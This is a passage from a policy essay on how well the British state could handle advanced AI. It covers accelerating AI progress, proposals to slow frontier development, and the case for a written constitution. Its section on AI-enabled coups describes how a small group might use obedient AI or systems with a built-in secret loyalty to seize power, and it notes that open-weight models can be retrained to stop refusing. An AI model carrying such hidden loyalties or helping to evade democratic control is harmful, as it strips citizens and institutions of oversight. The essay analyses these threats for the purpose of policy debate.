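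Ministers had plenty of warning about Covid in February 2020, because they could watch Italian hospitals filling up. They lost time between hearing the warning and acting on it. The same seems true of AI so far, since the AI Security Institute's letter reached the prime minister promptly but changed no developer's legal duties. Late warning is therefore the weakest step in the argument for Britain, provided that companies keep showing the institute their models.

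The state plainly lacks digital specialists, and its officials change jobs often, but few studies trace a particular bad decision to either problem. The shortage probably does most harm in routine cyber defence, because hospitals and benefits offices need their own staff to install security fixes and cannot rely on a world-class testing institute in London to do it for them.

There is better evidence that trust matters. In *The Lancet* in 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared Covid-19 infections across 177 countries. They found that scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict how well a country did. One such index had ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019. Countries whose people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. Trust in government is low in Britain, where 45% of respondents to the 2023 British Social Attitudes survey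 said they almost never trusted governments of any party to put the nation's needs above their party's, a record at the time.

A comparison between countries cannot prove that trust prevented infections, and it applies only partly to AI. A rule on training frontier models needs the co-operation of a handful of companies rather than the tens of millions of people needed for a lockdown. Public trust would matter more after an AI-assisted attack, if ministers had to ask people to stop using online banking for a week or to disbelieve a convincing fake video of the prime minister.

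In a 2009 study of American disaster spending and presidential elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Spending on AI safety is also preparation, and voters don't see the incidents it prevents. British ministers still sometimes fund such work, including the £500 million for AI testing and cyber security.

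### A century of technology in ten years

A government that is slow but eventually gets things right can cope with technology that changes slowly, but advanced AI may make technology change much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

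They start with the world's research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power that developers use to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after training were worth perhaps another threefold. Multiplied together, these gains make AI more than 30 times as strong each year by this measure. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once it does about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's rate.

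To show what this would mean for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People cannot think ten times faster to keep up, and many institutions have fixed timetables, so the effect would be like living through the last century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

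At that rate, more than 77 years' worth of technological change would have taken place between the green paper on online safety and the start of the child safety duties. The rate would vary by field, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

Some official timetables are also easier to change than the argument implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that in 2020 a key American meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' notice of such meetings. Britain's medicines regulator reviewed the data as they arrived and authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, more than a week before the American regulator did.

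The forecast depends above all on whether AI will speed up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out a condition under which progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no staff or computing power. The product of three quantities must be greater than 1: the progress that extra research effort brings, the extra effort that better models supply, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or roughly 15%. This means each one-point rise on an index of model capabilities would have to make AI researchers at least 15% more productive.

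Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is a compounded productivity gain of about 9% per point. On these figures, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is too high, which would make the gain per point even smaller, but they also find that the effect has been growing.

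Cunningham and colleagues cite two other measures from Anthropic. The number of lines of code each of its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although more code is not necessarily better code. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, an Anthropic model tested in April 2026 did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

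Cunningham and colleagues name institutional inertia as one likely consequence of rapid acceleration. Regulators, democratic procedures and legal frameworks might fall behind, and political elites might briefly gain power that they could use to capture institutions. These remarks take up two sentences near the end of the paper, and its model contains no government, so they are plausible conjectures rather than findings. They also note that politics can slow the technology. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

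### If organisations set the pace

Other researchers expect AI to transform society, but at a speed limited by how quickly people and organisations change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this prediction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while accepting that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly. If AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. Two of the three took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

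Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results a computer can check, where it has improved very fast. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. But results like this go out of date within months, and AI can speed up research a good deal without writing a publishable paper by itself.

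Governments have more time to respond to AI if Kapoor and colleagues are right, but bad government would still do harm. If institutions determine how quickly a country benefits from AI, a country with poor institutions will wait longer for better medicine and may also be slower to protect itself. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious institutional reform and say that resilience, the ability to absorb attacks and accidents, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their proposed reforms would be worth making even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right.

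Slow adoption also doesn't mean that misuse will spread slowly. Hospitals and ministries take years to change how they work, but a criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears. So even if AI changes the country's services at the pace Kapoor and colleagues expect, attacks on those services could change much faster.

### Slowing AI down

Governments could get more time if AI developers slowed down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). In July, more than a thousand AI company employees, including senior executives, had already signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools a slowdown would need (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

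In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

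The table measures some things the British state has done against the longest wait that Amodei proposed.

| Action | Time taken | Number of 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the steel Act of 2025 | 1 day | Less than 1 |
| Business committee's AI inquiry, from invitations to report | 8 weeks | Less than 1 |
| Precision breeding Act, passage through Parliament | 10 months | More than 3 |
| Online Safety Act, from introduction to child safety duties | 40 months | More than 13 |
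| Online Safety Act, from green paper to child safety duties | 93 months | 31 |

A 90-day wait would help the parts of the state that can act within weeks. The AI Security Institute could test a model thoroughly, a committee could question its developer, and ministers could decide whether to use emergency powers. But Parliament would not have time to pass an ordinary Act in response to the findings.

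Repeated waits add up, however. If a developer produces a new generation of models every four months, ten generations would pass in the 40 months between the Online Safety Act's introduction and the start of its child safety duties. A 90-day delay to each generation would reduce that to fewer than six, and a 14-day delay would reduce it to about nine. The real slowdown would be smaller, because developers could keep using their older models in their work during the wait.

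Companies seem unlikely to slow down much on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and US developers and policymakers fear losing their lead to China. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible". Anthropic's delays show that this is too strong, but a 14-day wait is much shorter than the one the company's chief executive thinks the law should require.

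Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, opposes the plan as "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply and small ones could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that Amodei's first essay had led to no new laws after 11 weeks. Only a government can bind every developer in its territory, so a slowdown that requires legislation depends on the same slow institutions it is supposed to help.

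### A small group seizing power

A faster executive would increase another danger, that of a coup carried out with AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people take over a state. In the past, they would have needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems could do that work. A leader might replace staff with systems that obey only the leader. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that seem to serve the public. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

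Nobody has carried out such a coup, but South Korea has shown how much it matters that soldiers can refuse orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and one commander later testified that he had disobeyed an order to drag members out. The members voted down the decree about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it. Drones that followed the president's orders might have kept the members from voting.

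In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to reject, and recommends that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons. He also warns that AI could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, which current civil liberties law did not anticipate. Amodei leads one of the few companies that might one day have such power, which gives him an interest in presenting governments as the danger, but his proposal would restrain both governments and companies.

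British law does little to constrain a prime minister who has a Commons majority. An Act of Parliament could postpone local elections, widen police powers or remove subjects from the courts' jurisdiction. Several senior judges suggested in 2005 that they might refuse to accept an Act that abolished judicial review, but no court has had to decide the point. The Lords could resist, but no law limits how many peers a prime minister may appoint, so a determined prime minister could create a majority there too.

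In practice, Britain has relied heavily on people's unwillingness to help a government abuse its power. Lord Sedwill's distinction between breaking the law and breaking a convention implies that civil servants would refuse to help with an unlawful plan. But ministers would not need those civil servants if they could give the work to an obedient AI system.

One of the oldest constitutional protections would weaken in a similar way. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament gives its consent partly by renewing the law on military discipline, with an Act every five years and a vote in each year between. If it refused, commanders would lose their legal power to punish soldiers who disobeyed. That would restrain a prime minister whom Parliament had turned against if the army relied on human soldiers, but not if it relied on machines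 that would obey without the threat of punishment.

For now, the state's weakness offers some protection. A government that still depends on decades-old computer systems could not quickly replace its civil servants or soldiers with AI. The leading models also come from foreign companies, which could refuse to help a British leader break the law. Open-weight models give less protection, because whoever runs one can train it to stop refusing. These obstacles are likely to shrink as the government modernises and open-weight models improve.

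### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, buy things, fight and pay taxes. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose bargaining power even if every law stays the same. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to a faster one that doesn't, and a ministry that needs to save money will hand one task after another to AI.

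British history gives the argument some support. In 1918, after the First World War had required millions of soldiers, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those who had served in the war from the age of 19. Campaigners had sought wider voting rights for decades, so military service was only one cause. Today income tax and national insurance, which come mostly from people's earnings, provide about two fifths of the government's revenue. Political scientists have long debated whether states funded by oil are less responsive to their citizens because they need less tax from them. Many studies find this pattern, but others dispute it, and Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its oil revenue.

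Pensioners show that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Most of them no longer work, yet British parties compete to protect the state pension because older people vote in large numbers. The example may be less reassuring if most of the population is in the same position, since far fewer workers would be paying taxes to fund what parties promise.

The legal system could change in the same gradual way. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and eventually to help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern AI. He thinks this could both strengthen and undermine the rule of law, and that people can still shape the outcome.

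In 2025 officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. People checked the results, which closely matched their own. This is a sensible way to save time. But if lobbyists use AI to write thousands of responses and officials use AI to summarise them, ministers will learn much less from the consultation about what people think. British courts require ministers to consider responses conscientiously, and it is unclear whether reading a summary that nobody has checked would be enough.

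Like the argument about coups, this one is a forecast, but it is harder to test because each step may look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency. Parliament would probably notice a coup within hours, but nobody in Whitehall has the job of measuring how much of the government's work people still understand and control.

### What one mid-sized state can affect

Ord's subtraction gives very different results for different dangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of an AI-driven emergency inside Britain over the next decade, and that better government would cut the chance of mishandling it from 50% to 30%. Reform would then lower the chance of a mishandled emergency by two percentage points. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a developer abroad loses control of a dangerous system, and that a good British decision could change the outcome in only one such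 case in 50. The same improvement in government would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500. A worldwide catastrophe would affect more than 100 times as many people, so even that small reduction could justify a lot of effort. But the result depends almost entirely on the guess of one in 50, for which nobody has good evidence.

Britain has some ways to improve those odds. Other countries can use what the AI Security Institute learns from its tests. The G20 presidency gives Burnham a year to propose common standards. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact on human control. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could apply directly to some frontier research, although DeepMind's American parent company could move the work elsewhere.

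None of this depends much on constitutional law. Ministers set up the institute without an Act of Parliament, and a prime minister needs no new power to host a summit. A country with the same constitution but more stable ministries and better-paid specialists could use these advantages more effectively. Constitutional rules matter much more to the danger that someone in Britain uses AI to escape control by Parliament, courts and voters. Having the developers abroad would do little to reduce that danger, because a prime minister could misuse an American model as easily as a British one.

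## Would a written constitution help?

A prime minister who wanted to use AI to escape control by Parliament and the courts would meet few legal obstacles in Britain. Reformers most often propose fixing this with a codified constitution that a Commons majority could not easily change. Andy Burnham favours one too, though mainly to help poorer regions. A constitution that limited power well might still leave government slow to respond to new technology, or make it slower.

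### Burnham's case

Burnham argued for a written constitution in *Head North*, his 2024 book with Steve Rotheram, the mayor of the Liverpool City Region. The House of Lords Library's *Debate on proposals for a written constitution* (2026) quotes their complaint that "unwritten and murky constitutional arrangements" let a few people hoard power, which they think is one of the main reasons Britain is so unequal. Their model was the German Basic Law, the constitution West Germany adopted in 1949. They answered the objection that voters have other priorities by saying that many places cannot get the services voters care about until they have more power.

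In June 2026, shortly before he became prime minister, Burnham promised to open a "No 10 North" to pursue "equivalent living conditions" across Britain, a phrase he took from the Basic Law. In August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK PM Burnham signals support for written constitution*, he said that "the lack of a constitution disempowers places", because people have to argue for things that ought to be fundamental. But his government's policy paper on devolution, *Rewiring the state*, does not mention a written constitution.

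The phrase "equivalent living conditions" has a different function in Germany. Article 72 of the Basic Law lets the federal parliament legislate in certain fields only where the country needs national rules, for instance to create such conditions. The phrase can justify central legislation, but it doesn't give people in poor regions a right to better services, so Burnham would need different wording to get what he wants.

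Lord Anderson tabled a motion for the Lords to debate proposals for a written constitution on 22 October 2026. The Library's summary for peers lists clarity, rights, limits on government and public understanding as arguments in favour, and loss of flexibility, stronger courts, low public interest and political division as arguments against, but it does not mention technology.

The Liberal Democrats and the Greens have long supported a written constitution, and the Scottish National Party wants one for an independent Scotland. The Conservatives and Reform UK both promised in 2025 to repeal the Human Rights Act and leave the European Convention on Human Rights. They would be very unlikely to accept a constitution that entrenched either, so the parties could agree on a rights chapter only if it contained very little.

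### Making the rules hard to change

In 2014 Robert Blackburn, a law professor at King's College London, drafted three possible texts for a committee of MPs: a non-binding description of the existing rules, an ordinary Act that gathered them together, and a constitution with higher legal force. Torrance lists four earlier attempts, starting with a Liberal Democrat draft in 1990 and including a bill by the Labour MP Tony Benn. A description or an ordinary Act would make the rules easier to find, but only a constitution with higher legal force would prevent a government with a Commons majority from changing them.

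It is hard for a sovereign Parliament to protect a law from being overridden later by a simple majority. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two thirds of all MPs, or 434, to vote for an early election. On 28 October 2019 MPs backed Boris Johnson's motion for one by 299 to 70, well short of the threshold. The next day the Commons passed a short bill to hold an election in December, which required only a simple majority. A written constitution could prevent this only if judges refused to apply later Acts that broke it. Approval in a referendum would give them a good reason to refuse, but no British court has ever had to decide the point.

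A two-thirds threshold might also protect less than it seems to. In 2024, Labour won 411 of the 650 seats with about a third of the vote, only 23 short of the 434 needed for two thirds. In Hungary, Fidesz won just over two thirds of the seats in 2010 with 53% of the vote, and replaced the constitution the following year without the support of any opposition party. Unless Britain changed its voting system, its constitution would need another safeguard, such as a referendum or the consent of the devolved parliaments.

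### When a prime minister ignores the conventions

The historian Peter Hennessy has made the best-known recent case for worrying about unwritten rules. In *Our unwritten constitution leaves us vulnerable to a future authoritarian government*, Hennessy (2026) recalls a friend's phrase, the "good chaps theory of government", for a system that relies on the decency of the people who run it. He thinks an authoritarian government is highly unlikely in Britain, but for the first time in his life he isn't sure that conventions would stop one. In October he said that a government with a big enough majority could change how Britain recruits senior civil servants and interfere with the choice of judges (Scottish Legal News, *UK's unwritten constitution vulnerable to political 'hijack', warns Lord Hennessy*).

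Public Law for Everyone's *Could it happen here?* (2025) describes a crisis that Hennessy and the historian Andrew Blick have imagined, in which a "limpet" prime minister loses an election and then a vote on the King's Speech but refuses to resign. By convention the prime minister must go, but no court would enforce that. The King could dismiss the prime minister, though doing so would draw the monarchy into a party dispute.

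Written law could deal with this quite easily. Under the Basic Law, the German parliament removes a chancellor by electing a successor, whom the president must appoint. The rule is short, nobody has to interpret a tradition to apply it, and new technology is unlikely to make it obsolete. Britain could adopt something similar in an ordinary Act, which would settle the question unless a government repealed it first.

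Prospect's *The UK constitution is more vulnerable than the US constitution* argues that a British government with a firm Commons majority could use ministers' existing Henry VIII powers to do what President Trump has attempted by executive order, on a far greater scale. British courts can quash a statutory instrument, but ministers with that majority could then pass an Act instead. An entrenched constitution would stop that. It would not prevent every abuse, since the American one did not stop the Commerce Department from forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models.

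The Lords Constitution Committee took up Hennessy's request for an inquiry. Its announcement, *The UK’s constitutional safeguards inquiry launched by Lords Constitution Committee* (2026), invited evidence by 28 September on whether British democracy is under threat and how to protect it. Lister, O’Brien and colleagues from Oxford Brookes University told the committee that unwritten norms once gave the country useful flexibility but now carry risks that outweigh the convenience. They count weak regulation of social media among the serious threats.

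James and Renwick, from the Constitution Unit, put more weight on government's ability to get things done. They argue that a healthy democracy needs effective government as well as checks on power, and that people who think democracy is failing to deliver may come to support dismantling it. On this view, slow government eventually endangers the constitution too, so a reform that added checks but made ministers less effective could defeat its own purpose.

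### Sumption's objections

Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, attacked Burnham's plan in the Telegraph in August. According to the House of Lords Library, he argued that any constitution worthy of the name would override all other law and require a special procedure to change, such as a referendum or a larger parliamentary majority. He thinks this rigidity is undesirable. In his 2019 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he had also warned that judges would end up deciding questions that belong to elected politicians.

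Sumption trusts politics more than most of his opponents do. In an endorsement printed in Policy Exchange's *Strengthening the Political Constitution* (2024), he wrote that parliamentary politics, however despised, helps protect Britain from a more authoritarian government. But his argument assumes that politicians will keep accepting defeat in Parliament and at elections, and Hennessy doubts that they will.

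An article in The Political Quarterly argues that informal rules develop too slowly to stop an authoritarian leader once a crisis has begun, so peers should decide well in advance which democratic rules they would defend. This is a good objection to the claim that Britain can adapt as it goes along. Gradual adaptation works when there is time to see a mistake and correct it. It worked for embryo research, but it could fail badly if a government used its first months in office to weaken the bodies that might have corrected it.

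A written constitution may also do less for public understanding than its supporters hope. The legal academic Brian Christopher Jones, who defends the present system in *In defence of the UK's unwritten constitution* (2023), disputed in an earlier book that a written text makes citizens better informed or more engaged. A text can also divide citizens. In 2020, 78% of Chilean voters chose to replace their constitution, but voters then rejected a left-wing draft with 388 articles in 2022 and a conservative one in 2023, so the existing constitution stayed in place. The process took Chile more than three years, and a similar one in Britain would take up time in the same government offices that are responsible for writing an AI bill.

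### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions are usually less permanent than the fear of rigidity implies. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the American scholars Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 constitutions from 1789 to 2005. They estimated that a typical one lasts about 19 years before the country replaces it. About 7% lasted less than two years. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and around 12 in Latin America. The American constitution, which people often have in mind when they picture a written one, has lasted far longer than most.

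Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton treat a constitution as a bargain between powerful groups. A war, an economic crisis or a change in who holds power can make the bargain worse for one of them. That group can try to amend the text, persuade judges to reinterpret it, or push to replace it. If amendment is too difficult, replacement becomes more attractive. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions lasted longer when they were detailed and fairly easy to amend, and when many groups had taken part in writing them.

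Surprisingly, detailed constitutions tend to last longer than short statements of principle. One proposed explanation is that groups which have negotiated the details have a greater stake in the document, and that a detailed text leaves less room for later disputes about what was agreed. But detail helps only if people can update it. India's constitution is one of the longest in the world, and parliament has amended it more than 100 times since 1950.

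This evidence is correlational, and political stability may explain why some countries both amend their constitutions calmly and keep them for a long time. Flexibility is also hard to measure. In a 2015 article, Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's habit of amending its constitution predicted future amendments better than the formal difficulty of doing so. A constitution can also last a long time without working well, since a government can leave it in place and ignore it.

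Still, the study weakens both Sumption's objection and part of the case for codification. A British constitution need not fix the country's rules for centuries, but the kind most likely to last would be fairly easy to amend, which would also make it a weaker barrier against a determined government. The US constitution is much more rigid. Its last amendment to be proposed and ratified within a few years lowered the voting age in 1971, the year Intel began selling its first microprocessor.

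### Old clauses and new machines

Old constitutional rights and powers have often stretched to cover technology their drafters could not have imagined. The Australian constitution of 1901 lets the federal parliament legislate on "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". Judges decided in 1935 that "other like services" included radio, and the phrase now supports laws on the internet. The constitution is hard to amend, and Australians have approved only eight of the 45 amendments put to them. It still allowed parliament to act quickly in November 2024, when it took eight days to pass a law barring children under 16 from social media accounts. It also did not prevent hasty scrutiny, as the public had about a day to comment on the bill.

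The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950, three years before scientists worked out the structure of DNA. It protects "private life" but says little about what that includes. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had breached this right by keeping the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. Parliament changed the law in 2012. Courts could probably apply a right drafted today in similarly general terms to AI systems of the 2040s.

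General wording creates uncertainty that can last for decades. The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution, which dates from 1791, forbids unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police who tapped a telephone line had not carried out a search, because they had not entered the house. The court did not abandon this view until 1967. In 2018 it ruled, again by five votes to four, that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records. The amendment's wording stayed the same throughout, and Sumption could fairly point out that one judge's vote decided its meaning in both 1928 and 2018.

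More specific clauses give judges less freedom but are tied to the technology of their time. Portugal's 1976 constitution forbids the state to give each citizen a single national number, which people then saw as the main way to link all the government's files on a person. Portuguese identity cards therefore carry separate numbers for tax, health and social security. Modern software can match records by name, address and date of birth, so the clause now offers much less protection, though it still causes some inconvenience.

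Switzerland wrote rules on reproductive medicine into its constitution in 1992. One of them allowed doctors to develop only as many embryos as they could implant straight away, which made it impractical to test embryos for inherited disease. Voters approved a constitutional amendment to remove this obstacle in 2015 and the detailed law in 2016, and the change took effect in September 2017. British doctors had reported pregnancies from tested embryos in 1990, and Parliament had let a regulator license the work. The Swiss change had clear public consent, with about 62% of voters backing it each time, but patients waited decades for it.

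Chile had a better experience with a narrow clause. In 2021 it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its highest court ordered an American company to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. The clause came early enough to shape a small industry, but one case brought by its own sponsor is weak evidence of its effect.

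A written British constitution would probably work best if it defined rights by what people are owed, regardless of the technology involved. It could give anyone seriously affected by an official decision the right to know the reasons, challenge them and have a person reconsider the case. That right would apply to decisions involving a clerk, the Post Office's Horizon system or a future AI agent. A computing threshold or a definition of "frontier model" belongs in a statutory instrument, because it could be out of date before a referendum could be held on it.

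Even a well-drafted right has drawbacks when it is hard to change. In 2025 Parliament used an ordinary Act to relax a rule inherited from the EU that restricted important decisions taken entirely by software. An entrenched right to human involvement might have blocked this. That would have pleased campaigners, but Britain would have struggled to allow automated decisions even if they turned out to be faster and fairer than human ones.

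### Would Britain have had an AI law sooner?

A written constitution would almost certainly not help. Ministers have not introduced the AI bill because they have not agreed on what it should do and would prefer an international deal first. A constitution can set out how to make a law, but it seldom gives ministers a reason to make one. South Korea and the United States both have codified constitutions, but only South Korea has a general AI law. Canada's constitution is largely codified, and its AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament.

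A code might have helped by placing duties on government that judges can enforce, as some constitutions do. In spring 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that a 2019 climate law left too much of the work until after 2030, and ordered parliament to set targets for that later period by the end of 2022. Parliament did so within about two months. A British duty to protect people from serious technological danger might produce similar rulings. But the German judges had an existing law with numbers in it to examine. Ordering a parliament to write an AI law from nothing would be a much bolder step, and a clear example of what Sumption fears.

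Burnham's main purpose for a written constitution is to spread power more widely, which could also slow technology policy. In October 2016 Germany's education minister offered €5 billion for computers and internet connections in schools. The German states are responsible for schools, and since 2006 the Basic Law had barred the federal government from most spending on them. The scheme therefore needed a constitutional amendment, which two thirds of both chambers had to approve. The states objected to parts of the first version, and the scheme did not begin until May 2019. If a British constitution gave English regions entrenched powers over health or education, ministers might need similar agreements before introducing AI in hospitals or classrooms.

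Regions with real power can also try things that a national government would not. If Manchester and Newcastle each ran their own trials of AI tutors, parents and ministers could compare the results, and a bad choice would harm fewer children. Burnham could use this to argue for devolution on technological grounds, but devolution does not require a written constitution, as Scotland has shown since 1999.

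### Would it have restrained rushed powers?

A written constitution could help more when Parliament rushes through a law that breaches human rights. While Britain was in the EU, its judges could refuse to apply an Act that conflicted with EU law. The High Court did this in 2015 to a data retention Act that Parliament had passed in three days the year before. Brexit ended that power for new Acts, so if Parliament rushed through a similar law on AI surveillance today, judges could only declare that it breached human rights. An entrenched bill of rights would restore a stronger remedy, but the remedy would come only after someone had sued and won.

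A code could also stop ministers from choosing the emergency law with the weakest safeguards, as they did during the pandemic. It might provide that any regulation restricting the whole population lapses after seven days unless Parliament approves it, whichever Act ministers use. The first lockdown could still have started when it did, but MPs would have had to vote on it within a week. They actually waited more than five weeks.

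The Italian constitution of 1948 contains a rule of this kind. Governments may issue decrees with the force of law only in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, and a decree expires after 60 days unless parliament converts it into an ordinary law. Governments came to use decrees for routine business and reissued them when they expired. The constitutional court did not stop this until 1996. Italian ministers still use decrees heavily, so the requirement of necessity and urgency has helped less than the deadline and a court prepared to enforce it.

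Any minimum time for debating a bill would need an exception for emergencies, or Parliament could not legislate as quickly as it did for the steelworks in 2025. Under that exception, an Act passed in under a month could expire after a year. Ministers could then act in an emergency, but to keep the law in force they would have to return with a new bill and allow the full time for debate.

### Strengthening the rules without a code

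Some reformers would keep the constitution uncodified but make it harder to change carelessly. In *The Unwritten Constitution of the United Kingdom*, Baker calls the lack of a special procedure for constitutional change a pressing problem, though he also sees shortcomings in written constitutions. Rycroft adds that nobody in government has the job of looking at the constitution as a whole over the long term, so a handful of politicians can make major changes for party advantage.

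In *Review of the UK Constitution* (2023), written for the Institute for Government and the Bennett Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Sargeant, Coulter and colleagues suggested giving the most important laws a special status as "constitutional Acts". A later Act could amend one only by saying so explicitly, and ministers could not use Henry VIII powers to change it. They did not propose a written constitution, because they saw too little public or political demand for one to be widely accepted.

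The protection against accidental repeal would change little, because judges have recognised a similar category of constitutional statutes since a 2002 case. The limit on Henry VIII powers would matter more. If ministers had a broad power to remove regulations for AI companies, for example, they could not use it to change the Human Rights Act. But Sargeant and colleagues would rely on convention and drafting guidance to enforce the limit, and a government of the sort Hennessy fears could disregard both.

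They also want a joint committee of MPs and peers that could delay a bill for further scrutiny and force a Commons vote. An independent Office for the Constitution would do the committee's research, much as the National Audit Office does for the Public Accounts Committee. Constitutional bills would spend at least 26 sitting weeks in Parliament, 13 in each House. Parliament sits for roughly 34 weeks a year, so this would take about nine months. Most AI bills would not count as constitutional and could move faster. A bill to transfer decisions from civil servants or judges to software might well count, and nine months seems reasonable for it.

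The Constitution Unit's 28 recommendations of July 2026 are more numerous and mostly smaller. According to Rozenberg's summary, the Commons would have to approve any suspension of Parliament and could recall itself from a recess, which would be useful in an AI emergency. A committee would take evidence on every bill that would benefit from it. A thorough review would examine how Parliament scrutinises statutory instruments, the form most AI rules are likely to take.

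Only two of the 28 deal directly with digital technology. One would make online platforms assess and reduce risks to democracy, with extra measures during election campaigns. The other would clarify the law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. None of the 28 would help the state find out what AI developers are doing, and ministers who adopted them all would still have no legal right to see an unreleased model. This is hardly a fault, since the Unit was writing about protecting democracy.

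### What the government has done

In *A Constitutional Reform Report Card*, written for the Constitution Society, Wallace (2026) gives Labour a D− for its work on ministers' conduct and a C− for reforming Parliament. Before the 2024 election, Labour had talked of an ethics commission with a statutory basis and the power to punish ministers without the prime minister's involvement. The Ethics and Integrity Commission that opened in October 2025 has neither. Hennessy worries most about a prime minister who ignores the rules, and such a prime minister could still abolish the commission.

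The table shows what had become of some of the main proposals by autumn 2026.

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Written constitution | The prime minister supports the idea, but there is no draft or timetable |
| Joint committee on the constitution | The Lords committee still works separately |
| Ethics regulators with a basis in law | New commission set up without one |
| New edition of the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how government works | Civil servants were working on it in August |
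| More independence for the Electoral Commission | Ministers' elections bill amended, though reformers want more |

PoliticsHome's *The steps Burnham can take to safeguard our constitution* (2026), by Lisa James of the Constitution Unit, points out that many of the remaining changes do not need an Act of Parliament. The Commons could change its own standing orders to give MPs more say over its agenda. Ministers could, on their own authority, publish better information about lobbying, which would make it easier to see which AI companies they had been meeting.

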